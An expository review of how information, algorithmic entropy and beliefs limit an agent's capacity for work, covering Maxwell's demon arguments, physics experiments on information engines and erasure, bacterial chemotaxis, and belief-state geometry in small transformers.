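Uncomputability also weakens Ebtekar and Hutter's claim that algorithmic entropy determines a system's actual capacity for work. Algorithmic entropy sets the maximum, but an agent may have no way of finding the program that would achieve it. Even if the agent has the program, running it may take a very long time. Bennett measures this time by *logical depth*, the running time of the fastest program whose length is close to the shortest possible.

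### Which computer, and which cells?

The choice of universal computer can change a state's complexity by up to a constant, but this matters little for large systems. Ebtekar and Hutter imagine two computers so different that a program translating between them takes 12 gibibytes even after compression, far more than any practical interpreter they know of. Switching between these computers would still change the calculated entropy of any system by at most 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, or about one part in five trillion for a litre of helium.

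The same difference is about 100 billion bits, which is more than many agents can store. For a robot with a gibibyte of memory, the worst-case bound would allow the algorithmic entropies calculated with two computers to differ by more than the memory's entire capacity. Practical interpreters are much smaller, so the theorems can still be informative about large memories. They are almost useless for a one-bit record like the valve robot's, because an unknown constant of even a few dozen bits would be much larger than the record.

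Someone could also design a computer with a complicated string built into it, which would make that string count as simple. Ebtekar and Hutter rule this out by requiring the computer to have an unlimited tape and a microscopic control head that is too small to contain much data. They suggest that the laws of nature may determine which strings are simple, and hope to make the argument rigorous in future work. They also assume that such a computer can run a short program for the laws of physics.

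In an online discussion of Ebtekar's summary, *Thermodynamic entropy Kolmogorov complexity*, one reader objected that a finite universe can't contain a universal computer, which needs unlimited memory. Another replied that the definition requires only a small machine with a tape that grows when necessary.

The theorems' largest physical assumption is the Markovian coarse-graining, in which the present cell alone fixes the probabilities for the next one. Some artificial systems provably meet this condition exactly. In the *multibaker maps* that Ebtekar and Hutter describe, each state has a visible part and an endless row of hidden digits. At every step the row shifts by one place, and a fixed reversible rule combines the visible part with the digit that arrives. The system is deterministic, but if the hidden digits start random and independent, each new one acts like a die roll for an observer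 who sees only the visible part.

These maps are examples of reversible laws producing irreversible behaviour, but nobody has shown that a real gas or computer chip has cells with this property. A weaker assumption, that the universe began in a typical low-entropy state, would guarantee that entropy never falls below its starting value, but not that it will be higher tomorrow than it was yesterday.

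The theorems also apply only to classical physics. Researchers have proposed several quantum versions of Kolmogorov complexity with different properties, and Ebtekar and Hutter say that extending their theory to quantum information is a wide open problem.

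## Whether an agent's capacity depends on anyone's beliefs

Ebtekar and Hutter give each coarse-grained physical state an entropy that doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, had argued that a physical object has no entropy until an experimenter chooses which of its properties to measure and control. One experimenter might describe a crystal of Rochelle salt by its temperature and pressure, and another by its temperature, strain and electric polarization. The two descriptions give the crystal different entropies, and neither is its true entropy.

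Daniel C argues that an agent's capacity for optimisation can't depend on an observer. The question arises because entropy limits what an agent can do, and entropy may depend on an observer. A demon with some blank memory can do a certain amount of work on a gas, and it can still do that work after a bystander changes their mind about what the memory holds.

### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, supported his view with an imaginary discovery. A partition divides a box into halves, each containing half a mole of argon at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition and the argon mixes. Physicists today would say the entropy hasn't changed, because they can't measure any difference between the argon before and after.

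Now suppose there are two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, differing only in that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an element nobody has discovered yet. Before mixing, the left half of the box happened to hold pure A1 and the right half pure A2. Physicists who knew this would say that mixing raised the entropy by one bit per atom, even if every atom moved exactly as it would have before the discovery.

This extra entropy has a measurable effect. A piston made of Whifnium lets A2 through and blocks A1, so A1 pushes the piston and does work as it expands into the whole box. A second piston, made of another new element, lets only A1 through and extracts the same amount of work from A2. Together they yield about 1,700 joules at room temperature, which the argon draws from its surroundings as heat. Someone who doesn't know about the two kinds of argon would see heat turn entirely into work while the argon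 stayed the same, an apparent violation of the second law.

Jaynes concluded that two people can assign different entropies to the same exact state without either being wrong. He compared extracting work to fishing, where the number of fish a person catches is an objective fact but depends on what they know about fish. On his account, the second law means only that nobody can reliably lower an entropy by manipulating the variables used to define it. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) also treats entropy as a measure of ignorance rather than disorder, and uses this to connect information with the work available from mixing gases.

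In Jaynes's example, the person who knows about Whifnium also has the means to use it. A physicist who has read about Whifnium but has no piston gets no work from the argon, and neither does someone who merely becomes convinced that there are two kinds of argon. Jaynes's argument therefore doesn't imply that a bystander's opinion can change what a demon can do.

The disagreement is about whether a state has an entropy of its own. A description fine enough to distinguish A1 from A2 needs about one more bit per atom after the mixing than before, whether or not anyone has discovered Whifnium. Algorithmic entropy therefore limits the work available to someone with every possible tool. Jaynes's entropy gives the work available with a particular set of tools, so an engineer without a Whifnium piston needs that figure.

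Algorithmic entropy also depends on a choice of coarse-graining. Jaynes objected in 1965 that when coarse-graining makes entropy rise, the rise reflects how we chose to divide up the states. Ebtekar and Hutter narrow the choice by requiring the coarse-graining to be Markovian, but more than one division meets this requirement, including one that puts every possible state in a single cell.

### Three ways to clear a subsystem

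Daniel C starts with where entropy can go when an agent removes it from a subsystem. The table shows how each quantity changes, in bits, when the agent clears a subsystem that holds 60 random bits. The change in the total is the sum of the changes in the three parts minus the change in the mutual information between the agent and the subsystem.

| Method | Subsystem | Agent's memory | Surroundings | Mutual information | Total |
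|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expel heat | −60 | 0 | +60 or more | 0 | 0 or more |
| Absorb the entropy into memory | −60 | +60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use an existing copy | −60 | 0 | 0 | −60 | 0 |

An agent that uses an existing copy still has the copy afterwards, but the copy no longer matches anything. Daniel C points out that Maxwell's demon can absorb entropy in the two steps described earlier, by copying the gas's state and then using the copy to put the gas in order. The last two methods therefore differ only in when the agent gets its information.

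A pattern in the subsystem reduces what every method requires. If a 1,000-bit program can print the subsystem's million bits, the agent needs to expel only about 1,000 bits of entropy, fill about 1,000 memory cells, or already have about 1,000 bits of information. If it expels heat, it has to compress the bits first, because the pattern disappears once the heat mixes with the surroundings.

### Free memory

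To show that capacity is objective, Daniel C describes a simple memory. The used cells come first, then a 1 that marks where they end, then 0s in all the remaining cells. In the memory 01101100, for example, the last 1 is the marker, so the used part is 01101 and two cells are free. Daniel C groups all 32 memories with five used cells into one coarse-grained state, which has an entropy of 5 bits. When the demon stores another bit, the marker moves one place, the entropy rises to 6 bits and one cell is still free.

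The Shannon entropy of this memory could be anything from zero to 8 bits, depending on what the person describing it knows. But how many more molecules the demon can record, and how many times it can run its engine, don't depend on what that person knows or on whether anyone else exists.

Counting free cells underestimates the demon's capacity if the used cells follow a pattern, because the demon could compress them. Ebtekar and Hutter's *negentropy*, the gap between a system's maximum entropy and its actual entropy, takes this into account. For a memory of n cells with contents x, it is

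J(x) = n − K(x)

Lloyd's limit on what a demon can do has the same form, with Shannon entropy in place of K. Ebtekar and Hutter also define negentropy for someone who has a record z:

J(x | z) = n − K(x | z)

This version depends on the observer, as Jaynes said entropy should, but only through a physical record that the observer holds.

### What happens when a bystander learns the contents

Daniel C then explains why a demon seems to have more capacity when we know what is in its memory. Our new belief is a physical change in our own brains. He argues that we have gained algorithmic mutual information with the demon's memory, which we can use to free some of that memory.

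We can check this by counting bits. Suppose the demon's memory has 100 cells, of which 60 hold random bits and 40 are blank. A bystander has 60 blank cells. They use an operation called XOR, which flips a cell in one row if the matching cell in another row holds a 1. XOR is reversible because repeating it undoes it.

The bystander first copies the demon's 60 bits into their own blank cells by flipping each cell that lines up with a 1. For example, if the demon has 1011, the bystander's 0000 becomes 1011. The bystander then uses the copy to flip the demon's cells in the same way. Since the two rows match, every 1 in the demon's row becomes a 0.

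| Stage | Demon's entropy | Bystander's entropy | Mutual information | Joint entropy | Demon's blank cells | Bystander's blank cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Bits copied | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Demon's memory cleared | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 0 |

The demon gains 60 blank cells and the bystander loses 60. Together they have 160 cells and a joint entropy of 60 bits at every stage, so their total capacity is always 100 bits. After the copying, only 40 cells are blank, and the other 60 bits of capacity come from the match between the two rows.

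The bystander's beliefs change when they make the copy, but the demon still has only 40 blank cells until the bystander acts, when it gains the other 60. Daniel C is therefore right that a change of belief doesn't alter the demon's own capacity. Jaynes is also right that the memory is worth more to someone who knows its contents, since J(x | z) is 100 bits for the holder of the copy. A second bystander who didn't know about the copy would see 60 random bits disappear without releasing any heat, much like the observer who didn't know about the two kinds of argon.

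The algorithmic version of this table ignores fixed overheads, which could be as large as 60 bits. But if the 60 bits come from coin tosses, Shannon entropy gives exactly the same figures.

In work on erasure, the energy required also depends on the records available. *The Free Energy of a General Computation* (2019) argues that the energy needed to erase a string is proportional to the length of its best compression, given all the information available to the erasing device. *Second Thoughts on the Second Law* (2018) gives the minimum as kT ln 2 × K(string | record), where the record stays unchanged. The minimum is about zero for someone with a copy of the string and about 60 units for someone without one.

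### Does every change of mind add information?

Daniel C writes as though any update about the demon's memory adds mutual information with it. The table shows whether this holds for several kinds of update. In each case, the memory holds 60 random bits, and the bystander starts out considering every 60-bit string equally likely and ends up certain of one.

| What changes the bystander's mind | Mutual information before | Mutual information after |
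|---|---|---|
| Reading the memory | 0 | 60 |
| An accurate report from an honest witness | 0 | 60 |
| Decoding a scrambled copy they already had | 60 | 60 |
| A whim | 0 | 0 |
| A made-up report from someone who never looked | 0 | 0 |
| A report from someone who looked and reversed every bit | 0 | 60 |

Testimony can be as good as reading the memory, but by the data-processing inequality, the bystander can't learn more from a witness than the witness recorded. Even if the witness says only that the number of 1s is even, the bystander gains one bit and can clear one cell. The last bit is then 1 exactly when an odd number of the other 59 bits are 1s, so using each of those bits in turn to control a flip of the last one always leaves it at 0.

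Suppose the bystander already has a random 60-bit key and a copy of the demon's bits XORed with that key. Neither the key nor the copy reveals anything about the demon's bits by itself, but together they determine them. Decoding the copy changes the bystander's beliefs as much as reading the demon's bits would, but it adds no mutual information. Before decoding, the bystander could already have cleared the demon's memory but did not know how.

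Imagining a string on a whim also changes the bystander's brain, and may make them just as certain. But if they use that string to flip the demon's cells, they almost always turn 60 random bits into 60 other random bits. A string imagined at random would match the memory about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A matching string would share 60 bits with the memory and clear it as well as a copy would, because algorithmic mutual information depends only on the two strings and not on how they came to match.

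Some false reports are useful and others aren't. A report from someone who never looked at the memory is no better than a guess. If a liar looked and reversed every bit, the bystander is wrong about every cell, but their record still shares all 60 bits of information with the memory. Using the record to choose which of the demon's cells to flip leaves a row of 1s, which anyone who notices can easily turn into 0s. A bystander who trusts the report will mistake the 1s for blanks and may waste work acting on the mistake.

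Apart from lucky guesses, a physical change in the bystander adds mutual information with the memory only if the new record depends on the memory's contents, either directly, through a chain of other records, or through a common source. The bystander must also not already have that information.

Daniel C concludes that an agent's mutual information with its environment determines its capacity for optimisation, but by his own classification this is true only of optimisation that uses an existing correlation. The bystander started with no information about the demon's memory but could still clear all 60 bits by copying them into blank cells. A more accurate claim is that an agent's information about a subsystem limits how far the agent can lower the subsystem's entropy without filling its own memory or expelling heat.

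### From control back to information

*Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, argues in the opposite direction, from successful control to information. It defines an agent as a pattern that keeps itself in existence using a model of the world, an objective and a planner. The pattern survives only if a regulator absorbs, cancels or exports the disturbances that would otherwise destroy it. According to the preprint, this regulator must share algorithmic mutual information with the world.

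The preprint relies on a recent theorem by Giulio Ruffini. According to an essay on the website Kolmogorov Theory about a related working paper by Ruffini and F. Castaldo, the theorem is that a regulator that compresses the world's readout must share "non-trivial" algorithmic information with the world. In this form, the theorem supports the general link between control and information. It doesn't specify how many bits a given amount of control requires, so it can't establish that the information determines the agent's capacity.

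The preprint's claim that large-scale regulation must produce heat is too strong. Its argument is that regulation turns many states into few and is therefore irreversible, but the agent in the three-way table can turn many states of a subsystem into one without expelling heat, by using a copy or filling blank memory. An agent with a finite memory that has to keep regulating indefinitely eventually runs out of both, and then it must expel heat. The claim may be meant for such agents, because the preprint is about patterns that persist. The preprint also says that a closed, reversible world conserves algorithmic information up to the description of its law and the elapsed time, which agrees with Ebtekar and Hutter.

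### Memory that nobody can compress in time

The strongest objection to Daniel C's view is that an agent may have capacity it can never use. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that quickly turns a short random string, called a seed, into a much longer string that no fast program can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. One design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key.

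Suppose a generator with a 256-bit seed has filled a demon's terabyte of memory. The memory's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of the seed plus the length of the generator program, perhaps a few thousand bits in all. The demon therefore has nearly 8 trillion bits of capacity by the algorithmic definition. To use them without the seed, it has to find a short description of the memory. A computer that tried a billion billion seeds per second would take about 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

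A cleverer method wouldn't help if the generator is secure. A fast program that could shorten pseudorandom strings by even 20 bits could also tell them apart from coin tosses, because almost no string of coin tosses can be shortened that much. No fast test can do this for a secure generator. *Learning to erase quantum states* (2025) uses a similar argument for quantum memories. If a fast procedure could erase pseudorandom quantum states with less work than truly random ones, we could tell them apart by measuring the work. So no fast procedure can reach Landauer's limit for pseudorandom states. Both arguments assume that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

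Ebtekar and Hutter acknowledge that K is the best compression achievable with unlimited running time, which no demon has.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Several researchers have proposed measures of information that take an observer's limitations into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set V of models that the observer can use to predict Y from X. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average value of log₂(1/probability) that any model in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it achieves without seeing X. The *V-information* is then

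I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information. Suppose instead that each model in V can read only one of the bystander's two rows, the key or the scrambled copy. The V-information about the demon's memory is then zero before the bystander decodes the copy and 60 bits afterwards, although the ordinary mutual information is 60 bits throughout. V-information therefore doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. It measures what the bystander gains from decoding, which algorithmic mutual information leaves out.

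V-information can also depend on which variable is being predicted from the other. If V contains only fast models, they can predict the pseudorandom memory perfectly from the seed, but can't predict the seed from the memory. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, which can be negative when a model would have predicted better without its input.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a time-limited observer can learn from what looks random to that observer. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimizes

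length of P + average of log₂(1/P(data))

The length of this program is the data's *epiplexity*, and the second term is its *time-bounded entropy*. The table compares three sources of n bits, where "small" means roughly constant as n grows.

| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | n | about n | small |
| 0101… or 1010…, with equal probability | 1 | small | small |
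| Secure generator with a k-bit seed | k | about n | small |

For a fast observer, the generator's output is as unpredictable as coin tosses and has almost no structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues point out that putting a time limit on Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture this. The generator runs quickly, so its output still has a short, fast program. Bennett's logical depth doesn't capture this either, because the program is slow to find but quick to run.

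A limited observer can also have more to learn from data than the rule that produced it. In Conway's Game of Life, an observer with unlimited time can run the rule, but one with less time does better to learn which shapes tend to appear and how they move. A program that captures those patterns may be longer than the rule.

These measures rely on the probability distributions that Daniel C wanted to avoid. V-information is an average over possible data, epiplexity is the length of a program chosen using such an average, and even the single-case version of V-information needs a model chosen using a distribution. They also measure prediction, and none of these papers shows that the measures limit how much work an agent can extract.

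### A limit for simple engines

Merhav (2026), in *Universal Work Extraction from Individual Sequences by Finite–State Information Engines*, derives a limit on work without assigning probabilities to the tape. His engines read a tape in segments, draw heat from surroundings at a fixed temperature, and have finitely many internal states. To find a tape's entropy, we count how often each block of a given length occurs, calculate the Shannon entropy of those frequencies, and divide by the length of the block. For the tape 0101…, blocks of one symbol give 1 bit per symbol, but blocks of two are always 01 and give zero. Let h be the value for very long blocks. For a binary tape, in units of kT ln 2 per symbol,

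most work an engine can extract = 1 − h

least work needed to erase the tape = h

A series of engines designed without knowledge of the tape can come as close as we like to both limits. We can also estimate h with a standard compression method, Lempel–Ziv parsing, which splits a string into pieces that each extend an earlier piece by one symbol. For example, it splits 010010110 into 0, 1, 00, 10, 11 and 0. Patterned tapes produce fewer, longer pieces. If this method can't compress a tape, no finite-state engine can use it as fuel.

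The limit is objective in Daniel C's sense, since nobody's opinion affects the frequencies on the tape, but it applies to only one class of machine. *Causality* (2016) argues that a reversible computer can extract as much work from the first N binary digits of π as from N zeros. Merhav's engines can extract no work from the same digits if every block of digits is equally common in π, which mathematicians suspect but haven't proved. Merhav notes that an engine with enough memory to store the whole tape would, in principle, escape his limit.

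A small piece of knowledge can therefore greatly increase the capacity that an agent with limited time can use. Suppose someone tells the demon the 256-bit seed of its pseudorandom memory. The demon can run the generator, use the output to flip its memory back to zeros, and free almost the entire terabyte. Its algorithmic capacity rises by at most about 256 bits, but it can now use nearly 8 trillion more bits. If V contains only fast models, the seed also carries nearly 8 trillion bits of V-information about the memory. A bystander with the wrong seed couldn't free any of the memory, however convinced they were that the seed was right.

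## Measurements in small engines, bacteria and trained networks

Szilard's engine was only a thought experiment for about eighty years. In *Information heat engine* (2010), Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues used measurements to make a tiny particle climb an energy slope, so that it gained more energy than they put in. Physicists have since measured the work an engine gets from one bit and the heat a memory releases when it is reset. Biologists have measured how much information bacteria gather while searching for food, and machine-learning researchers have read beliefs out of neural networks.

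### A particle that climbs a staircase

Toyabe and colleagues attached a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface at a single point, so the pair could only rotate. Electric fields gave the rotation an energy landscape like a spiral staircase. Collisions with water molecules knocked the pair up and down the steps at random, but downward jumps were more common.

A camera recorded the pair's angle every 44 milliseconds. If the angle was within a chosen range, a computer shifted the staircase so that the pair would settle one step higher. Otherwise, it left the fields unchanged.

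When the computer reacted within about a millisecond, the pair was in the chosen range in 5.9 per cent of cycles. Measurement errors were negligible, so each measurement provided 0.32 bits of information on average. The pair gained 0.09 kT ln 2 of energy per cycle, 28 per cent of Sagawa and Ueda's limit. About a quarter of the information came from cycles in which the pair was outside the range and the computer did nothing. A slow, reversible engine could in principle reach the limit, but this one shifted the fields abruptly.

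When the computer waited longer before shifting the fields, the pair gained less energy, and after long delays it went down the staircase instead of up. The record still matched the pair's position at the moment of measurement, but the pair had moved since then.

The demon here was a camera and a computer. Toyabe and colleagues did not include the energy these devices used in their calculation, and they point out that it exceeds the particle's gain.

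### A Szilard engine with one electron

In *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (2014), Koski, Maisi and colleagues came closer to Szilard's original cycle. They replaced the box with two tiny metal islands, cooled to about a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. One extra electron can hop between the islands, and its position corresponds to the side of the box that holds the molecule.

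At the start of a cycle, the electron is equally likely to be on either island. A detector records which one, and a rapid voltage change then lowers that island's energy, trapping the electron there. As the voltage slowly returns to its starting value, the electron begins to hop again and absorbs heat from the surrounding metal. The engine turns this heat into work.

Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of 0.75 units of work per cycle, and an average of 0.9 units in cycles when the voltage trapped the electron on the correct island. Koski and colleagues calculate that an engine that guessed, and so was wrong half the time, would lose 1.55 units per cycle. These three figures imply that a wrong cycle lost about 4 units and that about 3 per cent of cycles were wrong. A record that is right 97 per cent of the time carries about 0.81 bits, so the engine came within about 10 per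 cent of Sagawa and Ueda's limit.

The size of the voltage change has the same effect as the position of the partition in the engine with an unreliable record. Koski and colleagues chose a size that limited the losses from errors without giving up much work. From the energies and temperature they report, we can calculate that this size would be ideal for a demon with a credence of about 96 per cent in its record, which is close to the record's actual reliability. The engine therefore acted on a well-calibrated belief, and its confidence consisted only of the voltage setting.

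The record was in a detector outside the engine. The measured work doesn't include the energy needed to run the detector or reset its memory.

### The heat of erasing a bit

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) reports measurements of the heat released by erasing a bit of memory, which these engine experiments leave out. It gives the full details of an experiment first published in 2012.

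The memory was a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. A laser beam jumped rapidly between two spots, creating two wells that could hold the bead. The left well stood for 0 and the right well for 1. With a high barrier between the wells, the bead typically stayed in one well for about 50 minutes. To reset the memory to 0, the researchers lowered the barrier and moved the water past the laser faster and faster, so that drag pushed the bead into the left well. They then stopped the water and raised the barrier again.

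Slower resets released less heat. According to the fitted curve, a ten-second push released about 1.5 kT on average, and an infinitely slow one would release 0.72 kT. Landauer's principle gives a minimum of 0.69 kT. Some individual runs released less, and a few absorbed heat, which the principle allows because it limits only the average.

The agreement between the two figures is less exact than it looks. Each average had an error of about 0.15 kT, and the researchers didn't measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which was about a tenth of the minimum in simulations. They also averaged only over runs in which the reset worked. In one set of slow runs, only 80 per cent succeeded, and the average heat over all the runs in that set was 0.26 kT. That is above the minimum of 0.19 kT for such an unreliable reset, though well below the 0.69 kT minimum for a fully reliable one.

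Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, describe the 2012 experiment as a test of partial erasure. They tested the principle again with a feedback trap, which tracks a particle and applies forces that imitate a pair of wells.

Bérut and colleagues knew which well the bead was in at the start of every run, because they studied resets from the left and from the right separately. Their knowledge didn't reduce the heat, since they used the same procedure in both cases. Someone who acted on that knowledge could have left the bead alone whenever it was already on the left. This fits Daniel C's view that a bystander's knowledge of a memory has no physical effect until the bystander uses it.

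The experiment doesn't settle Norton's objection about the entropy needed to make each step reliable. Bérut and colleagues measured the heat the bead released, not the energy used to control it. During a thirty-second push, the laser beam carried more than 10²⁰ times Landauer's minimum energy.

### Acting on an estimate instead of a reading

In *Bayesian information engine that optimally exploits noisy measurements*, Saha, Lucero and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of using the same kind of measurement. Their engine lifts a heavy bead in water. A laser trap holds the bead as a spring would, while water molecules knock it up and down. When the bead appears to have risen above the centre of the trap, a computer moves the trap upwards. The researchers tuned the size of this movement so that, on average, the trap did no work on the bead. The energy that lifts the bead therefore comes from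 the heat of the water.

The naive version of the engine treats the latest reading as the bead's true position. The Bayesian version keeps a running estimate, using a method called a *Kalman filter*. Every 20 microseconds, it predicts where the bead will be next and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between its last estimate and the new reading. The noisier the readings, the smaller this fraction. The estimate encodes a belief about the bead's position in the form of a bell curve. The computer stores only the centre of the curve, and the noise level fixes its width.

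To make the readings noisier, Saha and colleagues dimmed the laser that detected the bead. The signal-to-noise ratio is the typical size of the bead's movements divided by the typical size of the reading errors. At high ratios, both engines stored energy at about 340 kT per second. The naive engine stopped working at a ratio of 0.7 ± 0.1, close to the predicted 0.64. The Bayesian engine could store some energy at any ratio, although very little when the readings were almost all noise. Its advantage was greatest near the ratio where the naive engine stopped working.

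The naive engine fails because it does not account for how rarely the bead makes large upward movements. Reading errors are equally likely in both directions, so when a noisy reading puts the bead above the threshold, the bead is usually lower than the reading. A delay of one time step adds to the bias. If the bead's movements and the reading errors are the same size on average, the best estimate from a single reading is only halfway between the bead's usual position and the reading.

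At a ratio of 0.7, a single reading carries about 0.29 bits of information about the bead's position, according to the standard formula for this kind of noise. The naive engine stores no energy from it. So even in a simple physical system, how much information an agent has doesn't determine how well it performs. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of interpreting a reading correctly, because the Bayesian engine also remembers past readings and so has more information than the naive one.

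The measured output doesn't account for the energy the controller uses. Saha and colleagues note that tolerating noisier readings might reduce the energy needed for measurement, while remembering past readings should increase the energy used. They leave open which effect is larger.

| Experiment | Where the record is | Main result | Energy counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyabe and colleagues | Camera and computer | 0.09 units of energy from 0.32 bits | Particle only |
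| Koski and colleagues | External detector | 0.75 units of work per cycle | Electron and islands only |
| Bérut and colleagues | The trapped bead | 0.72 kT of heat per bit in the slow limit | Heat from the memory, but not the laser |
| Saha and colleagues | Computer | Bayesian engine works at any noise level | Bead and trap only |

Together, these experiments support each half of Bennett's account of the demon, but none of them measured both the work from an engine and the heat from resetting the memory that controlled it.

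*Performance limits of information engines* (du Buisson, Sivak and Bechhoefer, 2024) reviews studies of the bead engine in surroundings with extra random forces. These forces can raise the engine's output by orders of magnitude, even above the energy needed to process the information. This doesn't violate the second law, because whatever produces the forces also supplies energy. Sagawa and Ueda's limit doesn't apply, since it assumes surroundings at a single temperature.

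### How many bits a bacterium uses

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no external computer, so any record it uses must be inside the cell. It swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. The cell is too small to compare nutrient concentrations reliably at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, the cell tends to swim longer before the next tumble, so it drifts towards the nutrient.

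Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, asked how fast a cell could drift with a given amount of information. They counted only information that flows from the nutrient concentration to the cell's behaviour. Ordinary mutual information between the cell's movements and the concentration would be misleading, because swimming changes the concentration a cell encounters, and so even a cell that ignored the nutrient would share information with it. The valve robot's coin toss shares one bit of information with the whole world for a similar reason.

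If this information arrives at a rate of I bits per second, the drift speed v satisfies

v / v₀ ≤ F √(I ln 2 / 12D)

Here v₀ is the swimming speed, D measures how quickly random turning makes the cell lose its direction, and F depends on how often and how sharply the cell tumbles. For a typical cell, F is about 0.53, so a hundredth of a bit per second is enough for the cell to drift at about 6 per cent of its swimming speed.

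Because of the square root, a very small amount of information can produce a noticeable drift. The do-divergence theorem has the same feature. Shifting a fair coin to 51 per cent heads requires at least 0.0003 bits per toss, and doubling the bias, to 52 per cent, quadruples that minimum.

To measure how much information real cells get, the researchers looked at the activity of a *kinase*, an enzyme that the cell's receptors control and that acts early in the pathway leading to a tumble. They tracked swimming cells to find out how quickly the concentration changes along a typical path. Then they fixed other cells in place, changed the concentration by 10 per cent at a time, and used fluorescent proteins to record the kinase's response in 442 cells. They also recorded how much its activity fluctuated in 262 cells when the concentration stayed constant.

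The information rate grows with the square of the gradient's steepness. In a gradient where the concentration rises by a factor of about 2.7 every 5 millimetres, the rate works out to 0.009 bits per second. A cell then needs almost two minutes to gather one bit, although about once a second it decides whether to tumble. The cells drifted at 66 ± 5 per cent of the maximum speed possible with the information they had. No cell could reach 100 per cent, because the best response depends on how the concentration is changing at that instant, and a cell needs time to measure that.

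This is the most direct evidence here that information limits what an agent can achieve. The researchers measured information and performance separately, and the cells performed not far below the limit.

### Far below the physical limit

A cell could gather more information than this. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued in 1977 that the random arrival of molecules at a cell's surface limits how accurately it can sense a concentration, and that bacteria come close to this limit. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) tested whether bacteria do come close by comparing how well an ideal observer could infer the present change in concentration from the arriving molecules and from the kinase's activity. They didn't count information about earlier changes, which no longer helps the cell climb the gradient.

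At the middle of the three concentrations tested, about 120,000 molecules reached the cell's receptors each second. In shallow gradients, the kinase activity carried about 1.4 per cent of the information in these arrivals, and less at the other two concentrations. In the steepest gradient, the share rose to about 10 per cent, because the physical limit levels off while the cell's information keeps growing. The best 5 per cent of cells may come about five times closer to the limit than a typical cell. Most of the loss comes from noise inside the cell.

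A cell can climb a gradient even if it is wrong about its direction on nearly half of its runs, because its progress adds up over many runs. Berg and Purcell assumed that it must be able to tell on each run whether it is heading the right way, which would require a signal-to-noise ratio above 5.3. In simulations, cells climbed a gradient with a ratio of 0.15.

By the square-root rule, a cell with a hundredth of the available information should climb about a tenth as fast as an ideal cell. The researchers suggest several reasons why evolution might not have closed this gap. The receptors have to work over a wide range of concentrations and detect many different chemicals, a more accurate sensor might take too much energy, and cells may not need one in the steep gradients they create when they migrate in groups.

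In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), the physicist Robert Endres considers the study compelling but warns that it relies mainly on information theory, not on independent simulations of the cell's biochemistry. He also suggests that cells may not need more information, citing a model by Brumley and colleagues, fitted to experimental data, in which results varied by only a few per cent across a wide range of noise levels. Such small variation is hard to reconcile with a strong link between information and speed, and a detailed simulation could help settle the question.

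Neither study of *E. coli* identifies the cell's beliefs. Mattingly and colleagues stress that the kinase's activity at a given moment isn't necessarily the cell's estimate of how the concentration is changing. That estimate might be spread over the recent history of several molecules. Their figures measure how much an ideal observer could learn from the kinase, but don't determine which interpretation map, if any, fits the cell.

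### Belief states in a transformer

Encoded beliefs are easier to look for in artificial neural networks because researchers can record every number inside them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such beliefs in small transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. They trained each network to predict the next symbol in sequences from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step.

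An observer who knows the process can keep a probability for each hidden state. If η(i) is the probability of state i, then after the symbol x the new probability of state j is

η′(j) = Σ η(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

The sum runs over the old states i, and P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process emits x and moves from i to j. This is Bayes' rule for a hidden state that can change.

One process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit, in that order. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees 1 then 0 considers the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. Both observers give the next digit a 50 per cent chance of being 1, but the first is certain that the digit after it will be 0, while the second gives that digit a 75 per cent chance of being 1. An observer's belief state can therefore contain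 more than a prediction of the next digit.

The main experiment used a process with three hidden states. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers fed the trained network every possible input sequence and recorded its *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. At each position, the final layer gave 64 numbers. The researchers used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best matched the ideal observer's three probabilities. Plotting these sums showed the fractal.

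A flexible enough method can find a pattern almost anywhere, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. The fractal was missing at the start of training and emerged gradually. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input was paired with the wrong one, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

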